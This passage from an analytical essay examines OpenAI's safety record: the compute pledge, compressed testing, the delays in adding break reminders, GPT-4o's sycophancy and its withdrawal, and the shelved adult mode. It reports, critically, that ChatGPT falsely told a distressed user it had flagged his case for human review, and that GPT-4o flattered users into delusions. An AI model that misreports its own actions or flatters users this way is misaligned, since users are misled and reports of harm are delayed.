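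In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

The 1–2% and 20% figures may have different bases, so comparing them does not establish that OpenAI delivered a tenth or less of what it promised. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and the company has bought a lot more since then. One of Kahn's sources also said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth.

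Suppose the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The table shows how much of its first-year share the team would have received under each reading if it got 1–2% of the company's total.

| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Delivered if total capacity stayed at 100 | Delivered if it doubled to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 5–10% | 10–20% |
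| 5% every year | 5 units | 20–40% | 40–80% |
| 1–2% a year, then the bulk in year four | 1–2 units | About all | More than all |

The reading kindest to OpenAI, that the team was on schedule, is hard to believe. According to The New Yorker, when Jan Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI also closed the team in May 2024, more than two years before the start of the fourth year, when the large final instalment was due.

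The text of OpenAI's announcement gives the company a somewhat better defence. It promised the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. If researchers elsewhere at OpenAI were using a lot of computing power on the same problem, the company could count that towards the 20%. It didn't answer Kahn's questions or offer him this explanation, but it disputes a claim in The New Yorker that it saved its better hardware for work that made money.

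Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike's resignation but did not address the 20% computing pledge. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and emphasised rigorous testing of models under development. If the company then shifted effort from future systems to current ones, ChatGPT's users might have benefited, but nobody has reported where the 25 reassigned people went.

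Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Leike, voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned. A sixth said the trouble had been there from the start. If the five are right, the team may have struggled partly because it had lost its only member with enough standing to argue for its share. Office politics would then explain the shortfall as much as the priority given to products over safety. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that it benefited OpenAI whether or not anybody planned to keep it.

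None of this computing power was for chatbots. The 2023 announcement says the new team's work was in addition to existing work on ChatGPT's safety and on risks that included "addiction and overreliance". It's unclear what the existing work on addiction involved, because OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment more than a year later.

Testing a chatbot for delusional spirals would also cost very little compared with what Superalignment wanted. Suppose a second model plays the user for 100 exchanges of 600 tokens each. Each model rereads the whole conversation every time it writes, so together they read about 6 million tokens and write 60,000. In 2025 OpenAI charged outside developers $2.50 per million tokens that GPT-4o read and $10 per million that it wrote. At those prices one conversation costs about $15, and a thousand cost about $15,000. A thousand conversations as long as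 Brooks's would cost about $1.4 million, even with rereading capped by GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens at a time.

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). That is about $95,000 a minute, so the shorter test would cost what OpenAI spends in ten seconds, and the longer one what it spends in about 15 minutes. Retraining a model to fix what the tests find costs more. Still, a shortage of chips can't explain why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025. More likely, too few people were assigned to build one, or nobody senior had asked for it to be ready.

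OpenAI can move computing power quickly when it wants to. In March 2026, when Anthropic had pulled ahead in the market for coding agents, OpenAI moved capacity from Sora, its video generator, to Codex, its coding agent.

### Days and months of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The Wall Street Journal later reported nine days. According to Beebom's summary of the Journal's report, researchers worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results, and Altman wanted to upstage Google. The two figures roughly agree, though the newspapers may have talked to some of the same people.

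A representative of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, told The Washington Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests. He had anticipated the problem, and in April he agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders, under which OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. Before the week of tests, the team had held dry runs for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But he admitted that the timing had been squeezed and said, "Let's not do it again." The team had to warn the advisers who review its results that they would have little time to do so.

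OpenAI published its written safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. In it, OpenAI says that it evaluates models thoroughly before deploying them. The company may have finished its tests in May and the report in August, but until the report came out, the public had to take its word for the results.

The spokesperson Lindsey Held also promised The Washington Post that OpenAI would allow more time for the process in future. But in April 2025, eight people, either staff or outside testers, told the Financial Times that OpenAI now gave them just days to evaluate new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while the testers of o3 had days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times also found OpenAI was spending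 less time reducing the risks it found. Many outlets carried the story, but all relied on the same eight people.

Heidecke answered that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company pointed to gains from automating its tests. This is a reasonable reply for some kinds of test. A thousand simulated conversations can run at once and finish in an afternoon, so counting the days spent on testing makes an automated process look more careless than it is. But the reply doesn't work well for tests on people. Automation could not have shortened the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which measured how people changed over a month.

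The Financial Times report raised another concern that is relevant to flattery, perhaps more than its sources intended. OpenAI sometimes tested intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and then kept developing it. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Testing a near-identical version may be good enough to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Personality changes more easily, since only a few changes to the training separated HH from GG. The Financial Times story appeared two weeks before HH, but it was about new models. How long OpenAI spent testing an update to an existing model isn't public.

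Another dispute over time came that December, during OpenAI's "code red" over Google's Gemini. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who had asked to delay GPT-5.2 so the company could improve it. OpenAI's reason for hurrying, as in Altman's memo, was that ChatGPT had to improve quickly to hold off a rival. The employees' reported objection was about general quality, and it would be a stretch to call it a safety warning. It shows that under competitive pressure OpenAI could keep a launch date despite objections from the people building the product.

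In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI was slowing down. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he told TIME. He was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the statement is weak evidence of the company's priorities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), OpenAI also froze or slowed some experiments and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works through reward signals. These actions are stronger evidence, because such delays hurt a company that has fallen behind a competitor.

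The pause followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents and signs that an unreleased model, Astra, could carry out more advanced cyberattacks. Neither ThePrint nor eWeek mentions any slowing of work on ChatGPT's tone or its effect on users. ThePrint reports that senior figures from OpenAI's safety, ethics and research teams had left in the preceding months. The slowdown was brief, since by November the public had both Astra and a later version of it.

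### What companies publish

Papers are the one output of safety work that outsiders can count. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical settings, hallucinations and sycophancy. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

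Only 4% of all the papers the companies published on generative AI matched, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The category closest to this subject, which the researchers call behavioural risk, covers sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. The companies had six such papers out of about 1,500, and none of the six dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

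Six is a surprisingly low number, but the method probably undercounts the papers. The search would miss a paper on loneliness or emotional dependence unless its abstract happened to use one of the search words. The researchers also left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests, and didn't collect papers from Meta's website. But the behavioural category includes persuasion and reward hacking, so there must be even fewer papers on sycophancy alone. The three papers the researchers single out all came from Anthropic.

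Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives steer companies away from studying harms caused by their own products, and that an interest in extinction risks pulls in the same direction. But universities, which have no chatbot to protect, had the same share of behavioural papers as the companies, roughly 0.4% (16 of about 3,600). Their main obstacle is a lack of data, because companies hold the chat logs, and this is Strauss and colleagues' main argument for outside access to the logs. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16% against 12% at universities.

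The data stop at the end of March 2025, four weeks before the HH update, so they cover only what companies had published before flattery became a public embarrassment. OpenAI's account of simulated deployment and Meta's analysis of agreeable replies both came later. A count of papers also misses unpublished work, so it can't distinguish a company that takes sycophancy seriously but keeps its methods private from one that ignores the problem. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's output between 2023 and 2024, and mention reports that it was holding research back for competitive reasons.

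## How long warnings took to become fixes

OpenAI finished releasing HH, an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, on a Friday in April 2025 and had decided by Sunday to withdraw it. A simpler change, a reminder to take a break during very long sessions, reached users at least four and a half months after the company's safety researchers suggested it.

Delays are useful evidence because outsiders can find dates even when companies hide their budgets. A delay runs from when somebody inside the company first knew of a risk to when the first fix reached users. The measured delay is usually a minimum, because somebody may have known of the risk before the earliest record of it. The date when somebody first proposed a response helps to show whether the company spent most of the delay without an answer or with one it hadn't acted on.

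| Warning | Known inside OpenAI | First proposal | First fix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users depend on Replika's chatbots | 2020 | Stop supplying Replika, 2020 or 2021 | Ban on adult content, 2021 | Under two years |
| Testers grow attached to voice mode | 2024 | A study, autumn 2024 | Break reminders, 4 August 2025 | About a year |
| The heaviest users fare worst | 21 March 2025 at the latest | Break reminders, about the same time | Break reminders, 4 August 2025 | At least 136 days |
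| Executives get strange emails from users | March 2025 | Unknown | GPT-5, August 2025 | About five months |
| Classifiers can detect constant agreement | March 2025 | Unknown | None announced by October 2025 | At least six months |

### Replika and the 2021 ban

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside developers could build products on OpenAI's language model. One was Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot friend. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their chatbots. Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. When the app started charging for erotic messages, they saw how dependent some users had become. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage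 depression and suicidal thoughts.

Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and others thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while their opponents thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content".

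The people arguing for caution won, but the decision cost OpenAI little. It gave up business from developers at a time when it had no popular chatbot of its own. The rule covered only sexual content, while Krueger's broader concern was that training chatbots to keep people coming back was itself a risk. A developer could still build a companion that lonely people came to depend on, as long as it avoided erotic messages. OpenAI later planned to lift the ban on erotic content for adult users of ChatGPT.

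The subject came up again in 2023, when Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI staff discussed how such models might manipulate people, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no resulting proposal or fix, so the episode is not in the table.

### Voice mode and the study with MIT

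In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice for ChatGPT that sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during the livestream that the company cut the sound. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often, and when the testing ended some told it "I'll miss you". OpenAI's safety researchers responded by designing a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). OpenAI released the feature before it had the results, and part of the study's data comes from customers who were already using it in late 2024.

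The study had two parts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which researchers surveyed users and ran automatic classifiers over more than three million real conversations. Each classifier was a language model that read part of a conversation and answered a question about it, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name, so nobody at OpenAI had to read the conversations. The classifiers rarely flagged most users' conversations, but for a few users they flagged more than half.

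The second part was a trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

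The amount of time people spent with ChatGPT mattered more than whether they spoke or typed. People who spent longer with it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels. For the same amount of time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, although this advantage faded with heavier use.

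OpenAI's response to the voice warning was fairly good up to this point. Staff noticed a risk, paid for a month-long trial and published results that didn't make the product look good. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, written a few days later, gave the company "real credit" for this and compared it favourably with Meta.

### The break reminder

The researchers had the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Three employees said some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea was dropped.

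OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) appeared on 21 March. That same month, Platformer's columnist publicly urged chatbot companies to copy the nudges social networks give to people who have spent hours in an app. OpenAI switched on such reminders when it announced them on 4 August, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). This was 136 days after the paper appeared, and the researchers must have known their results for some time before that.

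The study was large enough for what it measured. Among its 981 participants, the correlation between time spent and change in sociability was −0.217. In a group that size, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.03 in either direction. The observed correlation is about seven times that, too large to dismiss as luck, but it is still modest and accounts for only about 5% of the differences in how people's sociability changed.

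The study was much too small to detect cases like Allan Brooks's. If OpenAI's later estimate is right and 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, fewer than one such person would be expected among the 981 participants. The participants also used the product for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes, while Brooks averaged about 14 hours, so almost none of them can have had the kind of session the reminder was meant for.

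The complaint about rigour is partly fair too. The researchers registered their main questions in advance and randomised the voice and the topic, but not the time people spent, so the finding on heavy use is only a correlation. Someone who lost a job in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and more than 60% of the recruits didn't finish. Jason Phang, the OpenAI researcher who led the first part, told Platformer that the findings were "correlations from a preliminary study" and shouldn't support strong conclusions.

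So someone could honestly have doubted that heavy use was harming people. I don't think the doubt justified shelving the reminder, because a needless reminder does very little damage. A user who is happily writing a novel at midnight can dismiss it and carry on. OpenAI could also have tested the reminder by showing it to half of the people in long sessions. That would have varied the time people spent, which would have fixed the flaw the doubters had found.

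Fang and colleagues also made the more ambitious suggestion that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as a person uses it more, and encourage them to see other people. Caution made more sense here, because the evidence was mixed. Among heavy users, people assigned the cool, professional voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than those who typed.

### Emails to executives

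In the month the study came out, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman passed some of the emails on to senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". This is the best-supported date in the table, because a named executive confirmed it and had no obvious reason to place it too early.

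So OpenAI had two related warnings in March 2025. One group of staff knew that the heaviest users were doing worst, and another had emails from people who were apparently among them. According to the reporters, the company only "started to put the puzzle pieces together" after the failed April update and more reports online. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher on the study, told Platformer that March that ChatGPT was "very much geared as a knowledge worker". She expected wellbeing to matter as companies designed more chatbots to be companions. If that was the general view, executives may have seen the emails as an oddity, when they could have learned otherwise from the study.

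The first broad fix was GPT-5, which became the default model in August. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That month, OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The five-month gap between the emails and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because OpenAI would have released its next major model anyway. The emails may have changed how the company trained GPT-5, or they may have had no effect on its release date.

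In October, seven months after the emails, OpenAI introduced a fix specifically for people in distress. It retrained the default model with help from clinicians and began sending sensitive conversations that started with other models to safer ones. Retraining takes time, but rerouting might have been possible sooner because it uses existing models. OpenAI already had o3, which had done well in Anthropic's sycophancy tests. But o3 was slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI would still have needed a reliable way to recognise which conversations to send to it.

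### What Adler found in Brooks's transcript

Adler used Brooks's case to test whether OpenAI could have recognised conversations like his. He had the whole transcript and applied classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published with their study two months before Brooks asked his question about pi. Florida's lawyers cite the resulting percentages, including the more than 85% of checked messages that were labelled "unwavering agreement", as Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools able to detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore adds that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using the classifiers on live conversations.

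The percentages are hard to interpret because neither article compares them with rates for ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT also agrees with people a great deal. If the same classifiers marked 70% of the messages in a chat about holiday plans, a rate of 85% wouldn't be enough to identify a man in danger. Phang and colleagues wrote that they built the classifiers to describe broad patterns of use, and warned that the classifiers can misjudge individual conversations. If a company had referred every user above some threshold to human reviewers, it might have swamped them with false alarms.

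But OpenAI could have used a cruder signal, the time people spent chatting. Very few people talk to a chatbot for 14 hours a day for three weeks. Some of these accounts would belong to programmers or novelists, or be shared by several people. Running the classifiers on this small group would have taken little compute, and OpenAI had already run about 36 million classifications for its study.

When Brooks realised that he had been misled, he told ChatGPT to report what had happened. It answered that phrases such as "I'm in distress" automatically triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag", and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was waiting for human review as a "high-severity incident". In fact, ChatGPT could not start a review or see whether any automatic flag existed.

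False claims like this can make a company slower to learn of harm, because users who think they have reported a problem may stop trying to report it. Another ChatGPT user, who died in April 2025 in a confrontation with police, had believed the chatbot was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks was more sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints Adler's account of the exchange, which shows that the warning was clear. Brooks wrote that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", offered full transcripts and said he feared that others might come to harm before they got away. He said ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to contact the National Security Agency. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply explaining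 how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the information it remembered about him. He asked for the case to be escalated to the trust and safety team or the lawyers. The next answer was a general explanation of why chatbots make things up, with advice to give bad replies a thumbs-down.

That advice would have sent his complaint into the same stream of clicks that OpenAI had blamed, weeks earlier, for making ChatGPT too agreeable.

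OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used "an earlier version of ChatGPT" and that over the following months it had improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. It mentioned referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and the break reminders. This is consistent with the changes of August and October. But the reply answers only the part of Adler's criticism that concerns the model, because improving the model doesn't train support staff to recognise an emergency or get a classifier's results to someone who can act on them.

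A later lawsuit alleges a similar failure. A woman in California says that OpenAI's systems flagged her former partner as a threat while GPT-4o was feeding his delusions, and that a human reviewer restored his account the next day, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. She says she filed an abuse report in November 2025, was told it was serious and then heard nothing more. If the records support her allegations, OpenAI was still handling reports poorly half a year after Brooks wrote in.

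### Neglect, doubt or difficulty

A long gap between a warning and a fix doesn't by itself show that a company cared too little, because its staff may have honestly doubted the evidence or the fix may have been hard to build.

Technical difficulty is a good explanation for part of the wait for GPT-5. Making a model less agreeable without making it cold or less capable is a research problem, and it is especially hard in long conversations, where OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade". Difficulty explains almost none of the wait for the break reminder, which 9to5Mac compared to the ones that streaming services and social networks already use. Reading an email from a customer who reports psychological harm does not require new research either.

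The documented doubts about the reminder were reasonable up to a point. But people who honestly doubt a finding usually want a better study and apply the same standard of evidence to other decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no follow-up study and no trial of the reminder between March and August. The company apparently considered a study of 981 people too weak to justify a pop-up, yet it gave a new model, HH, to hundreds of millions of people based on a small A/B test.

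The remaining explanation is neglect, which needn't mean that anybody chose usage over safety. The reminder was unlikely to reduce OpenAI's count of daily users much, because that count ignores how long a session lasts. The researchers were unsure how hard to push, which suggests that they could advise the product team but had no say in what it built next. A feature that nobody senior had asked for could therefore wait indefinitely. Work on the reminder moved forward when reports of severe harm made it urgent.

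The dates may also mislead because reporters look into the warnings that came true. OpenAI employees have presumably raised many worries since 2020 that never came true, and the company may have fixed other problems within a week without telling anyone. Its own publications are not a reliable record of these cases. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that "reflect positively upon the company".

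Internal records could help show which explanation is right, mostly by giving the date when somebody decided to build the reminder, which the table lacks. If OpenAI approved it in April and engineers worked on it until August, it was harder to build than it looks. If OpenAI approved it in July and engineers finished it in a fortnight, the work was easy and the delay came before approval. In the messages from March, a reply asking for a larger trial, with a name and a deadline, would be good evidence of sincere doubts about the study's size, as would a decision to test the reminder on a few thousand people. If nobody answered the researchers' proposal, those doubts had little to do with the delay.

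## Decisions where safety would cost users

Break reminders drive away few daily users, so switching them on shows only that OpenAI had some concern about long sessions. A change that drives people away is much better evidence of how a company weighs harm against engagement. If a company expects a less agreeable chatbot to lose 1% of its users and releases it anyway, it must care more about preventing the harm than about keeping those users. If it cancels the release, it probably cares less about the harm.

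This reasoning works only if the company knew what it was likely to lose when it decided, and few such decisions are public. Two public examples are OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, which some users loved, and its plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, where caution meant giving up potential new business.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). GPT-5 validated users less, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have knowingly given up popularity for safety. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman told reporters a week later that the company had assumed just about everyone would be happy with a better model, and hadn't considered how attached some people were to the old one.

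*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) lists eight older models that OpenAI removed together, partly to get rid of a confusing menu. They included the less sycophantic o3 as well as GPT-4o, so OpenAI wasn't singling out the model that flattered people.

Users protested within hours of GPT-4o's removal. At midday on 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that it would come back for subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user could choose it again. The reversal reveals more about OpenAI's priorities than the removal does, because by then the company knew that some customers were angry and could check how many were cancelling.

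OpenAI kept GPT-5, the less agreeable model, as the default and restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, who could cancel. People on the free plan, who made up most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, stayed with GPT-5. Altman also said of GPT-4o that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it", rather than tying the model's future to how many of its users were in distress.

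### Freedom, grief and attachment

Many of the protesters argued that they should be free to choose their model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote in a post quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the switch. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Lai concludes that removing the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, though, so they are a poor guide to what most users wanted.

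The other main argument was that suddenly losing a chatbot is itself harmful. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson said some users might grieve as they would for a close friend. She also thought isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

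This is a strong argument for warning users and withdrawing GPT-4o gradually, but a weaker one for bringing it back with no end date, because people grow more attached the longer they use it. OpenAI could have announced that it was restoring the model for three months and used that time to help users switch to another.

The case against restoring GPT-4o is that the users who most want it back may be poor judges of whether it is good for them. Someone in a delusional spiral, for example, is likely to ask for the chatbot that agrees with him. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. That August, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the messages begging him to bring GPT-4o back were "clearly written by 4o".

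Charging for the model doesn't protect such people much. Allan Brooks bought a subscription during his spiral.

Altman proposed a reasonable test in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. He wrote that OpenAI should be proud if people rely on ChatGPT heavily but grow more satisfied with their lives over the years. He thought it would be bad if they feel better after each chat while being "unknowingly nudged away" from their longer-term wellbeing. Most of the disagreement about GPT-4o is about how many of its devoted users were in each group, and OpenAI hasn't published data that would settle it. Altman told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with the chatbot, but even 0.1% of 700 million users would be 700,000 people.

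OpenAI soon limited the choice of model it had restored. On 2 September, shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, Wu reports, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-chat. In *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025), supporters of GPT-4o complained that OpenAI was doing this "without consent or notification". The company had brought the model back to satisfy these customers, but was now withholding it in the conversations where many of them valued it most.

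### Retirement at 0.1%

In late October, during a livestream dominated by questions about GPT-4o, Altman said the model was causing some users harm they didn't want, but promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for the time being. The Wall Street Journal reported both remarks in an article reprinted by the Greek news site To Vima. So for at least three months, OpenAI offered a model that its chief executive considered harmful to some users.

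On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. This gave users 15 days, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons: newer models now had the warmth and creativity that people had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings: OpenAI found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

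Companies more often do the opposite, giving a safety reason in public for a commercial decision. OpenAI may have avoided citing safety here because the plaintiffs' lawyers could have quoted that explanation in court. If the Journal's sources are right, the public statement makes OpenAI look less concerned about safety than it was.

The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted the model. Free users couldn't choose it, and subscribers had to pick it from a submenu in every new chat. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Estimates of the actual number range from about 100,000 people in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article to hundreds of thousands in the Journal's.

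OpenAI gave up little by retiring GPT-4o in February. If half a million people had been paying $20 a month and all of them had cancelled, the company would have lost $120 million a year, about 0.2% of the $50 billion it expected to spend on computing in 2026. It would also have saved the cost of running an old model. The retirement shows that OpenAI was willing to accept a small loss, but not what it would have done if a tenth of its users had still preferred GPT-4o.

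Case counts do not by themselves show that GPT-4o was unusually harmful. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, told the Journal that most of the 300 delusion cases it had collected involved this model. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for well over a year, so most cases would probably have involved it even if it had been no worse than its rivals.

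After withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI continued to sell it to outside developers, and some users set up their own versions that way. But on 17 February, according to Wu, it removed the developers' copy of the version used in ChatGPT. The newest unchanging version still available to developers dates from November 2024, before the spring 2025 updates that Altman had called too sycophantic.

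### Adult mode

In the summer of 2025, Altman cited sexual chatbots as something OpenAI would refuse to build. When an interviewer asked him for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning, he answered, "We haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet," in an exchange The Information quoted. At the August dinner, he criticised companies that make anime sex bots because they "see that it works", and told reporters, "You will not see us do that."

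On 14 October Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of care over mental health, but had now mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that he also promised a version that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o". In the interview, he had objected to gimmicks that get people to use ChatGPT all day, and that objection applies to text too. He could still say he hadn't broken his word, since OpenAI planned text only, with no avatars.

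Altman defended the plan on the grounds of adult freedom. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the rules to those for R-rated films. The plan was somewhat consistent with OpenAI's decision in February 2025 to relax its Model Spec to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts. The Journal reported that Altman had also suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He announced the plan in the same month that Turley set the target of 5% more daily users.

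His claim about mental health was only partly true. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had reduced poor replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%, a large improvement that still leaves 20% to 35% of them.

Altman's post also surprised his own staff. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced its wellbeing council, whose job, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), is to advise the company and pose questions. In January 2026 staff briefed the council on adult mode, and its members unanimously objected, arguing that erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way in. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council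 that it would go ahead anyway. That month, in the post announcing GPT-4o's retirement, it told the public it was still making progress on a version for adults.

Error rates supported the warning about minors. OpenAI was relying on software that guesses a user's age, and at one point it took minors for adults about 12% of the time. With some 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. If one in ten of them looked for erotica, 1.2 million would get it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

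Age prediction gives each account a score, and a company can lower that error rate by setting a stricter threshold for treating someone as an adult. This keeps out more teenagers, but it also puts more adults into the restricted version, and some of them will leave rather than prove their age. Requiring identity documents from everyone would keep out even more teenagers but probably lose more users. OpenAI had told Nolan that it would default to the under-18 version whenever it was unsure. A 12% error rate suggests that the software often scored accounts wrongly with high confidence, or that OpenAI hadn't yet set the threshold very strictly.

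### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI moved the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again, to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed that the feature was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026), and OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

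The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times story, gives several reasons for the decision. Staff and advisers worried about attachment. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company was also narrowing its product range and closed its video generator, Sora, the same week.

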